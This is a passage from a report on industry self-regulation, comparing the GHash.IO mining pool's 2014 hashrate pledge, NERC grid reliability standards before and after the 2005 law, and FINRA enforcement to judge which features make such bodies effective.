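When two versions of the ledger exist, miners accept the longer one. A dishonest operator can pay a merchant and then secretly build a rival chain in which the same coins return to the operator. Once the merchant has handed over the goods, the operator publishes the rival chain. If it is longer, other miners switch to it and the payment disappears. An operator with more than half of the mining power will eventually get ahead. It could also discard other miners' blocks or keep chosen payments out of the ledger. It couldn't spend other people's coins, because users' software rejects blocks with invalid payments.

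### GHash.IO's promises

CEX.IO, a London bitcoin exchange, owned the mining pool GHash.IO. In January 2014 the pool's share rose from 32% to 42% in 24 hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *GHash.IO mining pool getting too big* (2014), and users filled Bitcoin forums with calls to leave it. Someone had already used the pool to reverse payments in 2013, though CEX.IO denied any involvement (CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack*). GHash.IO promised to "take all necessary precautions" to stay below 51%. It said it would temporarily stop admitting new mining facilities and would let customers who rented its machines use them in other pools.

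The promise lasted about five months. On 13 June GHash.IO had about 48% of the network's computing power, while the next largest pool, Discus Fish, had 11%. Hacking Distributed, a blog by computer scientists at Cornell University, reported that GHash.IO had held a majority three times, for longer each time, and had reached 55% for about 24 hours. On 16 June CEX.IO said it would never attack Bitcoin. It rejected "temporary solutions" and proposed a meeting of the leading pools, according to CoinDesk's *Ghash.io*.

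The meeting took place in London on 9 July. According to CEX.IO's summary, *51% Discussion* (2014), the 15 participants agreed that no technical solution was ready. GHash.IO announced that it was "not aiming to overcome 39.99%" of the network's computing power. If it came close, it would ask miners to take their machines elsewhere. It also planned to encourage other pools to make the same pledge, and planned to lead a committee that would fund work on a permanent solution. Peernova, which was developing a pool, said it would adopt a similar cap, according to CoinDesk's *GHash Commits to 40% Hashrate Cap at Bitcoin Mining Summit*.

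Neither Discus Fish nor BTC Guild, another established pool, was on the list of participants. SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out that for over a year BTC Guild had had a plan to raise its fees and close registration if it grew too large. GHash.IO, which charged no fee, had only offered to ask its miners to leave.

### How safe is 39.99%?

A pool with less than half of the power can still reverse a payment if it is lucky. Merchants protect themselves by waiting until miners have added several more blocks, often six, before they hand over the goods. Nakamoto's formula gives the attacker's chance of success:

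*P = 1 − Σ<sub>k=0 to z</sub> (λ<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup> ÷ k!) × (1 − (q ÷ p)<sup>z−k</sup>)*

*q* is the attacker's share of the power, *p* is everyone else's share, and *z* is the number of blocks the merchant waits for. The attacker finds an average of *λ = z × q ÷ p* blocks in that time. The first bracket is the chance that the attacker has found exactly *k* blocks, and the second is the chance that it never catches up from there. The formula adds up the chances of failure for each *k* and subtracts the total from 1.

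An attacker with 40% of the computing power finds an average of four blocks while the other miners find six. Its chance of ever catching up from two blocks behind is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)<sup>2</sup>, or 44%. The full formula also accounts for the attacker finding more or fewer than four blocks in that time, and gives 50.4%.

| Attacker's share | Chance of reversing a payment after six blocks | Blocks needed to cut the chance below 0.1% | Waiting time at ten minutes a block |
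|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 30% | 13% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 50.4% | 89 | About 15 hours |

The formula is approximate because it assumes that honest miners find blocks at exactly the average rate. An exact calculation gives 0.06%, 16% and 49%, which leads to the same conclusion.

When the pledge became public, the Bitcoin developer Friedenbach posted the figures for a 40% attacker in *Mining Hashrate Caps* (2014) and asked someone to explain to the pool why its limit was "still not acceptable". An attacker that abandoned an attempt when the other miners had found six blocks would lose the rewards for about four of its own, or $60,000 at June 2014 prices. That is a small loss for an attacker trying to reverse a payment of several million dollars.

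Hacking Distributed had proposed a limit of 25%, partly because of a different danger called selfish mining. A pool that finds a block can keep it secret for a while, so that other miners waste effort on a puzzle it has already solved. A pool with more than a third of the mining power can earn more than its fair share this way, even with a poor connection to the network. A pool at the 39.99% cap would still be large enough to do this.

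### What made the pool shrink?

GHash.IO had already shrunk by the time it made the pledge.

| Date | Share of the network | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2014 | 48% | A large miner begins to leave |
| 16 June 2014 | 31% | CEX.IO rejects temporary solutions |
| 20 July 2014 | 32% | The pledge has just become public |
| January 2015 | 12% | CEX.IO suspends part of its business |

The July figure comes from a message quoted in *What has Bitcoin achieved?* (Laurie, 2014). GHash.IO was already well below its cap in July and had lost most of its share six months later, so it probably never had to turn anyone away to keep its pledge.

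Small changes in these figures mean little, because they are estimates from a limited number of blocks. At one block every ten minutes, miners produce 144 a day. For a pool with 40% of the power, the typical error in a one-day estimate is:

*√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 144) ≈ 4 percentage points*

CoinDesk saw the fall from 42% to 38% in January as a sign that miners were leaving, but luck could easily explain it. Luck could also explain the 55% recorded in June if the true share was slightly below half. Luck is much less likely to explain the 17-point fall in three days.

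The best explanation for that fall is that miners left the pool. On 13 June BitFury, a company that ran large mining facilities, said that it had moved 1.5 petahashes per second of mining power out of the pool and would move more within 72 hours, according to CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014). (A petahash is a million billion guesses.) The first withdrawal was probably less than 2% of the network's power, but the later ones could have been much larger. BitFury machines had supplied 45% of the pool's power in January, according to NewsBTC's *GHash.IO Releases Official Statement on 51% Hashing Power Threat*. A few large miners may therefore have contributed more to the fall than thousands of angry forum users did.

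Tech Monitor reported that a denial-of-service attack also took GHash.IO's website offline in June. The attack may have interrupted mining or driven some members away, but a brief outage would not have kept the pool's share near 32% for another five weeks unless miners had left for good.

GHash.IO lost more mining power that summer. The mining statistician organofcorti (2014) found that the pool lost about 10 petahashes per second on 23 August, the same day that an unknown miner appeared with about the same amount. One large customer had probably left to mine alone. Discus Fish became the largest pool, but GHash.IO regained first place by late September.

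The pool's share also fell because miners outside it added new machines. In January 2015, NewsBTC put the pool's computing power at 42 petahashes per second, or 12% of the network. The same power would have been about 22% of the network in late August 2014, when the total was 195 petahashes per second, based on organofcorti's figures.

The falling price of bitcoin hurt every pool, and it came too late to explain most of the decline in this pool's share. CEX.IO blamed the price and the growing difficulty of mining when it suspended its "cloud mining" service, through which customers rented its machines. The pool's active accounts then fell from 34,000 to 6,000, according to CoinDesk's *Cloud Mining Suffers as Hash Rate Plateaus*, but by then the pool had already lost most of its share.

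### Concentration in 2025 and 2026

Mining appeared to become less concentrated for a few years. b10c found in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025) that the two largest pools together had less than 30% of mining power in May 2017. In December 2023, the two largest had more than 55%, and the six largest had 90%.

No single pool has recently come close to GHash.IO's peak. The table below combines b10c's figures for April 2025 with two weekly counts from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*.

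| Pool | April 2025 | About June 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 30% | 32% | 27% |
| AntPool | 19% | 15% | 21% |
| F2Pool | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| ViaBTC | 14.5% | 9% | 10% |
| SpiderPool | not given | 11% | 7% |

In the year to mid-2026, the three largest pools mined 58.1% of all blocks, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*. Their operators could therefore jointly carry out the 51% attack that people had feared GHash.IO would carry out alone.

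These shares depend on the names that pools attach to blocks, which can be misleading. A pool sends its miners a template, a draft block with a list of payments. A small pool can pass on a larger pool's template and put its own name on the finished block. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), b10c found several pools sending out templates identical or very similar to AntPool's. In March 2025, some of these pools also sent out the same kind of faulty instructions, which is further evidence that they shared a source.

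b10c estimated that AntPool and these apparent partners together controlled about 40% of the network's power in the first half of 2024, and perhaps in 2023 too. That share reached the limit in GHash.IO's pledge, although no single name in the ledger accounted for it. By April 2025, the group and Foundry each had more than 30%.

Ownership can also hide concentration. AntPool belongs to Bitmain, the dominant maker of mining machines. Pools affiliated with Bitmain held at least 30% of the market from October 2016 to early 2021, according to research quoted by DSHR's Blog (2025). That period includes May 2017, when mining looked least concentrated.

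Pool shares can also overstate an operator's control, because members who own their machines can take them elsewhere. This doesn't apply when the operator owns the machines, but the ledger doesn't show who owns them. Some blocks also carry no recognizable name. In 2014 organofcorti wanted these to be only 2% to 4% of all blocks, so that a large pool could not hide much of its mining power among them.

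### Which safeguards worked?

The public ledger and miners' freedom to leave were the main checks on GHash.IO in June 2014. Outsiders noticed the pool's growth within a day, without an inspector or the pool's permission, which they could not do with a chemical plant or an AI company's computers. Miners could then switch to another pool within minutes by changing a setting. The freedom to resign weakens most safety bodies, but it restrains a pool's operator because the operator's power comes from the members' machines.

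Free riding weakens this safeguard, because a miner who leaves a pool may have to pay another pool's fee, while everyone who owns bitcoins benefits. Many miners stayed with GHash.IO through the warnings in January. Miners also can't respond to hidden concentration, as when several pools use one operator's block templates.

The fear of destroying bitcoin's value did not stop the pool from reaching a majority, but it may have stopped an attack. Nakamoto argued that a majority miner would earn more by following the rules than by undermining its own wealth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put a figure on this in Liberty Street Economics' *Bitcoin* (2014). At $400 a bitcoin, a group with 51% of the power would earn:

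*0.51 × 25 bitcoins × 144 blocks × $400 = $734,400 a day*

After paying for electricity, it would keep about $434,000 a day, which it would probably lose if it attacked. The economists warned that this deterrent would weaken as the reward for each block halved about every four years. The price has since risen much faster than the reward has fallen. At the early October 2026 price of about $86,000 and a reward of 3.125 bitcoins, the same share would earn nearly $20m a day before costs.

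But the calculation treats the pool as one business. GHash.IO charged no fee, so it earned little directly from its members' machines. An operator like this has much less to lose from an attack than the members do.

People who own Bitcoin mining machines have a stronger reason not to attack the currency. Budish (2019), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, argued that nobody had attacked Bitcoin partly because these specialized machines are useless for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in the currency would make them nearly worthless. Smaller currencies have had less protection. Budish noted that in May 2018 attackers used a majority of the mining power to steal about $18m from Bitcoin Gold. Its miners used ordinary graphics cards, which keep their value if the currency fails.

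Some attackers might want the price to collapse. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining* (2013) compared them to Goldfinger, the James Bond villain who planned to make America's gold radioactive so that his own would be worth more. An attacker could now profit by betting against bitcoin in financial markets. In *Bitcoin Security*, Dubach describes a 2024 study of such attacks, some of which would need less than half of the mining power. Dubach also lists practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of obtaining enough machines and electricity unnoticed and the risk that exchanges might refuse to pay out.

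A majority pool could also abuse its power too quietly to frighten investors. Hacking Distributed suggested that such a pool might delay payments from a few wealthy users until they paid higher fees, or occasionally discard a competitor's block and blame a slow connection. A reader of the Princeton post replied that such abuse would leave traces in the ledger and that nobody had found any. The post's author agreed that many abuses would be visible but warned that private threats might not be.

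## Before and after legal backing: NERC and FINRA

GHash.IO's promise had no legal force, and until 2007 neither did the US power grid's reliability rules. The organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) wrote voluntary standards for almost 40 years before it could enforce them, so its history helps show what legal power adds to a private body. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the AI companies' model, has stronger powers, and its record shows which problems remain despite them.

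### A grid shared by competitors

In November 1965 a blackout left about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario without power. Utilities founded NERC in 1968 to prevent another one, while Congress was considering a law on reliability.

Unlike chemical companies, utilities share a physical grid. When a line fails, the power it was carrying moves almost instantly to other lines, including those of neighbouring companies. By 2003 operators in about 140 zones balanced supply and demand across the continent. NERC's central rule required each zone to be able to lose its most important line or generator without starting a wider failure.

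Suppose that three identical lines bring power to a city, and that each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts. If each is carrying 800 megawatts when one fails, the other two must carry:

*3 × 800 ÷ 2 = 1,200 megawatts each*

The two remaining lines would be overloaded and could fail too. The operator therefore has to keep the total below 2,000 megawatts, which any two of the lines can carry. If a line does fail, the operator has 30 minutes to prepare for losing another, which here means cutting the total to 1,000. Following the rule can be expensive, because the city may have to use a local power plant while a cheaper one far away stands idle. An operator that ignores the rule saves money but exposes its neighbours to the risk.

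### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, whose Davis-Besse reactor was still closed because of its corroded lid, also ran the grid in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the company lost control of that grid. FirstEnergy's control-room computers began to fail at 2:14 that afternoon, and the company had no procedure to ensure operators knew whether their warning systems worked. Between 3:05 and 3:57, three major lines failed because the company had let trees grow too close to them. Smaller lines then failed, and soon after 4:10 the blackout spread far beyond Ohio.

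About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, some of them for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4bn to $10bn.

NERC identified seven violations of its standards. For example, FirstEnergy had not restored its system to a safe condition within 30 minutes of losing the first line, and its equipment did not adequately warn operators of dangerous changes. NERC had no power to fine the company. The Task Force's most urgent recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, "with substantial penalties for non-compliance".

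The Task Force also found problems that penalties alone would not have solved. Some NERC standards were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could interpret them as allowing unsafe practices. The regional reliability council had not independently reviewed FirstEnergy's voltage limits. Auditors visited too rarely and did not check compliance with every rule, and utilities did not have to act on the audit results. The Task Force concluded only that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the start of the blackout. That caution was reasonable, since a utility that doesn't know its alarms have failed may break a rule unintentionally.

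### What the 2005 law changed

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to put one private organization in charge of writing and enforcing reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became mandatory in June 2007. One of them required utilities to control trees near major lines. The standards bind every company that owns or operates part of the main grid, even if it resigns from NERC.

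Industry experts still draft the standards. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write the standard itself. This keeps the technical work with people who run power systems, although it also gives the industry a chance to delay or weaken a rule.

The law set a maximum fine of $1m a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. If that limit had applied in 2003, the fines for seven violations lasting one day each would have totalled at most $7m, or less than 0.2% of the lowest estimate of the damage. But some faults, such as inadequate monitoring equipment, can last much longer, and a single violation that continued for a year could bring a fine of up to $365m.

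Actual penalties have been far below that. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25m in 2009 over a blackout the previous year. In 2019 NERC announced a $10m penalty for 127 violations of cybersecurity rules, an average of about $79,000 each. NERC withheld the company's name for security reasons, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy.

Most violations are minor, and NERC usually closes these cases without a fine once the utility has fixed the problem. This leniency encourages utilities to report violations themselves, and most violations are found that way. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a rise may only mean that utilities are looking harder or reporting more honestly.

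### Blackouts since 2007

The United States has not had a blackout as large as the one in 2003 since the standards became mandatory. This is weak evidence that the law worked, because the two largest blackouts in the Northeast were 38 years apart. If that were the average interval, the chance of none in the 19 years after 2007 would be:

*e*<sup>−19/38</sup> *≈ 61%*

A smaller blackout in September 2011 suggests that some operators were still breaking the central rule. The loss of one line in Arizona led to failures that cut power to about 2.7 million customers there, in southern California and in Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators were not prepared to lose that line and could not see enough of what was happening on neighbouring systems. Investigators had found much the same in Ohio eight years earlier, when the rules were voluntary.

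NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025* reported some improvements but warned that the margin for error was shrinking. According to Utility Dive, conventional power plants had a forced outage rate of 9.2% in 2025, while the historical rate rarely exceeded 8%. Coal plants and one common type of gas plant caused most of the increase, and most large coal units are more than 40 years old. These figures reflect the condition of the plants more than NERC's work. As with INPO, there are no American non-members to compare with.

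### The Texas winter failure of 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power plants across Texas just as people needed more heating. The state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to prevent a total collapse of the grid. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and state officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

NERC's standards apply in Texas, although FERC does not regulate the state's electricity market. The emergency power cuts followed the reasoning behind those standards, since a deliberate blackout was much less dangerous than an uncontrolled one, which might have lasted for weeks. But no mandatory NERC standard specifically required power plants to prepare for cold weather.

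After cold-weather power plant failures in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC investigated and recommended better protection against freezing. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. During the February 2021 storm, freezing caused about 44% of the unplanned plant outages and breakdowns, more than any other cause. NERC was already drafting mandatory rules by then, but FERC did not approve them until August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023.

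NERC had therefore been able to enforce its standards for almost 14 years without a standard for one of the grid's most obvious weaknesses. Legal backing does little to reduce a hazard until a standard covers it. Some remedies were also outside NERC's authority, because the 2005 law does not let NERC or FERC order companies to build more power plants.

### How FINRA got its powers

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers the next year. In 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA.

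Membership was voluntary at first, but the law let the association bar members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so expulsion was expensive. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for most firms that deal with the public. FINRA now oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 individuals.

FINRA can also punish people who have never joined. Eric Smith owned most of a company with a brokerage subsidiary but did not register with FINRA. Four investors put $130,000 into bonds he had promoted with false or misleading statements. FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from working with any member firm. In *Eric Smith v. SEC* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld FINRA's authority over him because he controlled a member.

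The government does not fund FINRA or choose its leaders, but the SEC reviews FINRA's punishments and rules, and can change the rules. *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, describes the disciplinary process. FINRA brings charges before a three-member panel, and the accused can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. If someone refuses to pay a fine, FINRA has to rely on the SEC to enforce it in court.

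These reviews can correct mistakes, but they may take years. FINRA charged Frank Black, the owner of a small brokerage, in 2015. It fined him and his firm $243,000 and barred him for life. FINRA's council reduced the fines to $146,000 but upheld the ban. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred until it ruled in December 2023. The SEC lifted the ban, halved the remaining fines and returned part of the case to FINRA, partly because FINRA had handed over evidence too late. FINRA dropped that part in 2025, but the rest was still before an appeals court in March 2026.

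SEC supervision also gives self-regulatory organizations some protection from antitrust law. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone and telegraph links to two outside dealers without giving them a hearing. In 1975 the court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A private body that punished a competitor without government supervision would have a much weaker defence.

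Legal authority doesn't remove an industry's influence over the body that regulates it. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against Nasdaq dealers who had coordinated their price quotations, which raised costs for investors. The SEC thought that dealers had too much influence over the organization. This fits the models van Koten discussed, though here the government stepped in late.

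### FINRA's caseload

FINRA punishes members far more often than the chemical association did. It expelled 19 firms and barred about 1,100 individuals between 2020 and 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*.

| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines and surrendered profits | Firms expelled | Individuals barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | $60.7m | 2 | 246 |
| 2021 | 782 | $97.9m | 1 | 269 |
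| 2022 | 743 | $64.4m | 7 | 227 |
| 2023 | 610 | $103.2m | 5 | 178 |
| 2024 | 730 | $75.6m | 4 | 182 |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found 431 in 2025, down from 552 in 2024. Total sanctions still rose by 77%, from $87m to $154m, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose from $59m to $75m. But restitution, the money FINRA orders firms to return to customers, fell by 35% to about $15m, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Most of the overall increase must therefore have come from orders to give up improper profits.

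None of these figures shows how much misconduct FINRA prevented. A falling caseload could mean that brokers are behaving better, that FINRA is choosing bigger cases or that it is catching fewer offenders.

Expulsion is probably a more credible threat to small firms than to large ones, because expelling a bank with a huge number of customers would disrupt their affairs too. According to its *News Releases & Statements*, FINRA fined UBS Financial Services, part of a global bank, $20m for failures in its controls against money laundering, and expelled Reid & Rudiger, a small New York brokerage. These two cases are consistent with that explanation but don't establish a pattern.

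### Advisers who offend again

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides better evidence on FINRA's limits. It followed every US financial adviser from 2005 to 2015, using the employment and disciplinary histories that FINRA makes public. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and more than 15% did at some of the largest firms. Roughly a third of those with records were repeat offenders.

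In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues found that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. If the rest kept working where they were, then for every 100 offenders:

*50 who kept their jobs + 0.44 × 50 who found new ones = 72 still in the industry*

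The firms that hired these advisers also tended to have worse records. Egan and colleagues suggested that such firms survive by serving customers who know less about finance. Misconduct was more common in places with many elderly people and fewer educated ones. Publishing a broker's record therefore mainly helps customers who look it up and understand it.

The records are imperfect because they include settled complaints that an adviser may never have admitted. The study also can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA. It does show that FINRA left many known offenders in the business even though it had the power to bar people. Some of their offenses were probably too minor to deserve a ban, but a fivefold risk of new misconduct would justify closer supervision. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to require firms with unusually bad records to set aside money they can't freely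 spend.

### Frauds that examiners missed

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65bn, almost none of which existed. His brokerage was a member of FINRA, and he had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor and chaired the Nasdaq stock market.

FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined Madoff's brokerage. They missed his fraud partly because he ran it through an investment advice business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. But in 2009 a committee of FINRA's board concluded that examiners had come across facts that, in hindsight, they should have pursued.

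The SEC had authority over both businesses and still missed the fraud. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992. Its investigators never checked his supposed trades with an independent party, which would have shown that he hadn't made them. They had the legal power to do so, but some were inexperienced and too ready to believe his explanations.

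FINRA also missed warnings about Allen Stanford, whose $7bn fraud collapsed two months after Madoff's. The same committee found that at least five sources had told FINRA between 2003 and 2005 that certificates sold by Stanford's firm might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that FINRA had authority over certificates issued by a foreign bank and did not pursue the matter far enough.

FINRA is better placed to find abuses that leave traces in market data. Its computers processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, and it referred 1,369 cases of suspected market abuse to the SEC and other authorities that year. But a search for suspicious trades can't find a fraud like Madoff's, which involved no trades. To catch one, an examiner has to doubt what the firm says and check it against someone else's records.

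### Challenges in court

Brokers have argued for years that a private organization should not have this much power. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has been the most persistent. In 2019, FINRA accused it of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A panel ordered the firm to stop and repay more than $2.3m, and FINRA later decided to expel it. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA began a faster expulsion in 2023 after finding that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times.

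In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the faster procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules accordingly. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and in April 2026 a federal judge dismissed the whole suit. She held that FINRA is a private body whose powers are acceptable because it is subordinate to the SEC. Alpine planned to appeal again, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

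FINRA has therefore kept its powers, but only by accepting closer government control over expulsion, its most severe sanction. The extra review protects firms from wrongful expulsion, but it also gives a firm that is harming customers more time to continue. That delay would be a serious weakness in an industry where a violation could do irreversible damage within days.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Smith argued that he deserved a jury too. The appeals court said he "may well have been entitled" to one but rejected his claim because he hadn't first raised it with the SEC. The Legal Intelligencer's *The Impact of 'Jarkesy'* (2026) explains that courts had traditionally let self-regulatory organizations try their own members because the members had joined voluntarily. One of the judges, Eric Murphy, questioned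 whether the government can make people give up a jury trial as a condition of working in a lawful occupation.

If other courts adopt this argument, FINRA may have to take some fraud cases to court, where they could be slower and more expensive. Two more brokerages filed a constitutional challenge in Delaware in April 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026). Compulsory membership stops a broker from escaping punishment by resigning, but makes it harder for FINRA to argue that its members agreed to be judged in private.

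## Comparison across cases: which features go with success

FINRA has inspectors, fines, compulsory membership and a government supervisor, yet many known offenders still work in its industry, so strong powers don't guarantee good results. Comparing bodies with different powers, members and hazards gives some idea of which features matter most.

The table below covers six cases, two of them before and after a major reform. A hazard is "measurable" if outsiders can detect it before an accident. "Control over new entrants" means a newcomer has to accept the rules to do business.

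| Case | Shared loss from one firm's accident | Few, stable members | Outside inspection | Costly sanction | Government backstop | Measurable hazard | Separate from lobbying | Control over new entrants | Outcome (strength of evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before outside certification | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Pollution fell no faster than at other firms (fairly strong); perhaps fewer accidents (weak) |
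| Responsible Care after outside certification | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No discernible effect on emissions (fairly strong) or accidents (weak) |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Utilities accept costly standards (good case studies); reactors improved, but INPO's share is unknown (weak) |
| UL | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Makers changed their products (good); fewer fires and deaths (weak) |
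| Center for Offshore Safety | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Some improvement in the industry, but the center's share is unknown (weak) |
| GHash.IO pledge | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Does not apply | No | The pool stayed under its cap, probably for other reasons (good data on its size) |
| NERC before the 2005 law | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | A utility broke seven standards before the 2003 blackout (strong, but one event) |
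| NERC after the 2005 law | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Utilities report and fix violations (good); fewer blackouts (weak) |

### Disputable entries

The "yes" for INPO's sanctions matters most. INPO can't fine anyone, but a utility that left could lose its insurance. If that didn't count as a sanction, INPO would be an apparently successful body without sanctions, which would support the theory that peer pressure can be enough.

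GHash.IO's pledge gets a "no" because it set no penalty for breaking it. Miners did punish the pool by leaving in June 2014, but they could have done that without a pledge.

The entry for Responsible Care under outside inspection is "partly" because its outside auditors examined procedures, not emissions. The same applies to the auditors of offshore operators' safety management systems. Both entries could reasonably be "yes", which would make it look even less likely that outside inspection is enough by itself.

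The chemical industry gets a "partly" for shared loss. Chemical firms still worry about the industry's reputation, but once the programme began, investors stopped marking down other firms when one had an accident. Oil companies can limit their losses by drilling elsewhere if the Gulf closes. UL gets a "no" because a dangerous radio does little damage to other radio makers, and fire insurers bore much of the loss.

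The chemical association had roughly 180 members, but few joined or left. There were few large mining pools, but they grew and shrank within months. The grid had about 140 control zones in 2003, and their operators couldn't move elsewhere.

The chemical association's codes had only a partial government backstop, because federal agencies regulated chemical plants but didn't enforce the codes. UL's backstop was also partial, because many cities required tested wiring and equipment but other goods needed no test. The offshore regulator requires audits, but it can apply its safety management rules only to operators, not to their contractors.

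Most hazards are rated "partly" because outsiders can measure emissions or unplanned shutdowns much more easily than the risk of a catastrophe. INPO and NERC count as separate from lobbying because neither is the industry's lobby group, but their members still have a lot of influence. Utility executives sit on INPO's board, and industry experts draft NERC's standards.

### Why the table can't separate causes

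The three rows with a costly sanction, INPO, UL and NERC after 2005, are also the ones with the best evidence that companies changed their conduct. This could be a coincidence. If a feature appeared at random in three of the eight rows, the chance that it would be in exactly those three is one in 56. With eight such features, the chance that at least one would match is:

*1 − (55 ÷ 56)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 13%*

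The real uncertainty is greater, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case turned out. The features also tend to occur together. All three bodies with costly sanctions also have outside inspection and are separate from their industry's lobbyists, so any of these features could explain their results. A formula that weighted all eight features would also need a starting level, and eight cases can't determine nine unknowns.

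A larger sample might not solve this problem. The UK government's *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a review of evidence from many sectors, found that most schemes rely on all or most of the design elements it examined.

Famous cases are also not a random sample. Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon led to presidential commissions, while a body that quietly prevents accidents or dissolves attracts little research. Nash found only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of US national trade associations, and studied mainly the chemical industry codes.

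A change within one body is better evidence than a comparison between two bodies, because the hazard and most of the members stay the same.

### Inspection and sanctions

The clearest change of this kind came in 2005, when the chemical association began requiring outside audits without adding fines or emission limits. Researchers found no discernible effect on emissions, so outside audits of procedures were not enough in that industry.

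The 2005 energy law gave NERC a federal supervisor, the power to fine utilities and authority over every company on the main grid all at once, so nobody can say which of these made utilities take its standards more seriously. The cold-weather rules are a narrower test. NERC could already fine utilities when it answered the 2011 freeze in Texas with voluntary guidance, and plants there froze again ten years later. That one storm shows that guidance from a powerful body can leave a serious hazard in place, though not how many failures a binding rule would have prevented.

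INPO spent more than two years trying to persuade Peach Bottom's executives to change. Within 13 months of the regulator's shutdown order in March 1987, both of the company's leaders had left. INPO had the same inspectors and the same access to the executives before and after the order.

Monitoring was almost perfect in the GHash.IO case, but publicity alone did not restrain the pool for long. Everyone could see its size in January 2014, and it still grew to about half of the network by June. It shrank when miners moved their machines out of it.

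Airlines are another example. Before 2001 they often had to audit each other to share flights, and their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), estimated that duplicate audits had cost more than $3bn in the 1990s. IATA created a single audit to replace them. *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* describes how the audit spread. IATA completed only 39 audits in 2004. That autumn the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to accept the audit when American airlines took on foreign partners. In 2009 IATA made it a condition of membership, and 23 airlines lost their membership as a result. By 2013, 388 airlines had passed, including 150 that didn't belong to IATA.

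Airlines evidently wanted the certificate once regulators and partners accepted it. But the study measured participation, not accidents. IATA's staff had also designed the audit so that every well-managed airline would pass, which means it can exclude badly managed airlines but gives well-managed ones less reason to improve.

A rule that costs members money therefore seems to need both a check on the hazard itself and a sanction that costs more than compliance. Both may be unnecessary if the measure pays for itself, as Responsible Care's better early record on accidents suggests.

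*Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the companies that run AI models for customers. It argues that voluntary rules bind only those who sign them, and that a company's statements about its own compliance mean little without a trusted outside verifier.

### Can insurers replace a regulator?

The sanction can come from outside the body that writes the rules. UL relied on insurers and retailers, INPO relies on an insurer and a regulator, and the chemical distributors' association responded to its members' suppliers. These outsiders can substitute for one another to some extent.

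UL's history is the best evidence that insurers can do some of a regulator's work. Sprinkler makers began changing their designs because insurers read UL's reports, at a time when few laws required tested products. Standard-setting bodies therefore do not always need a government backstop.

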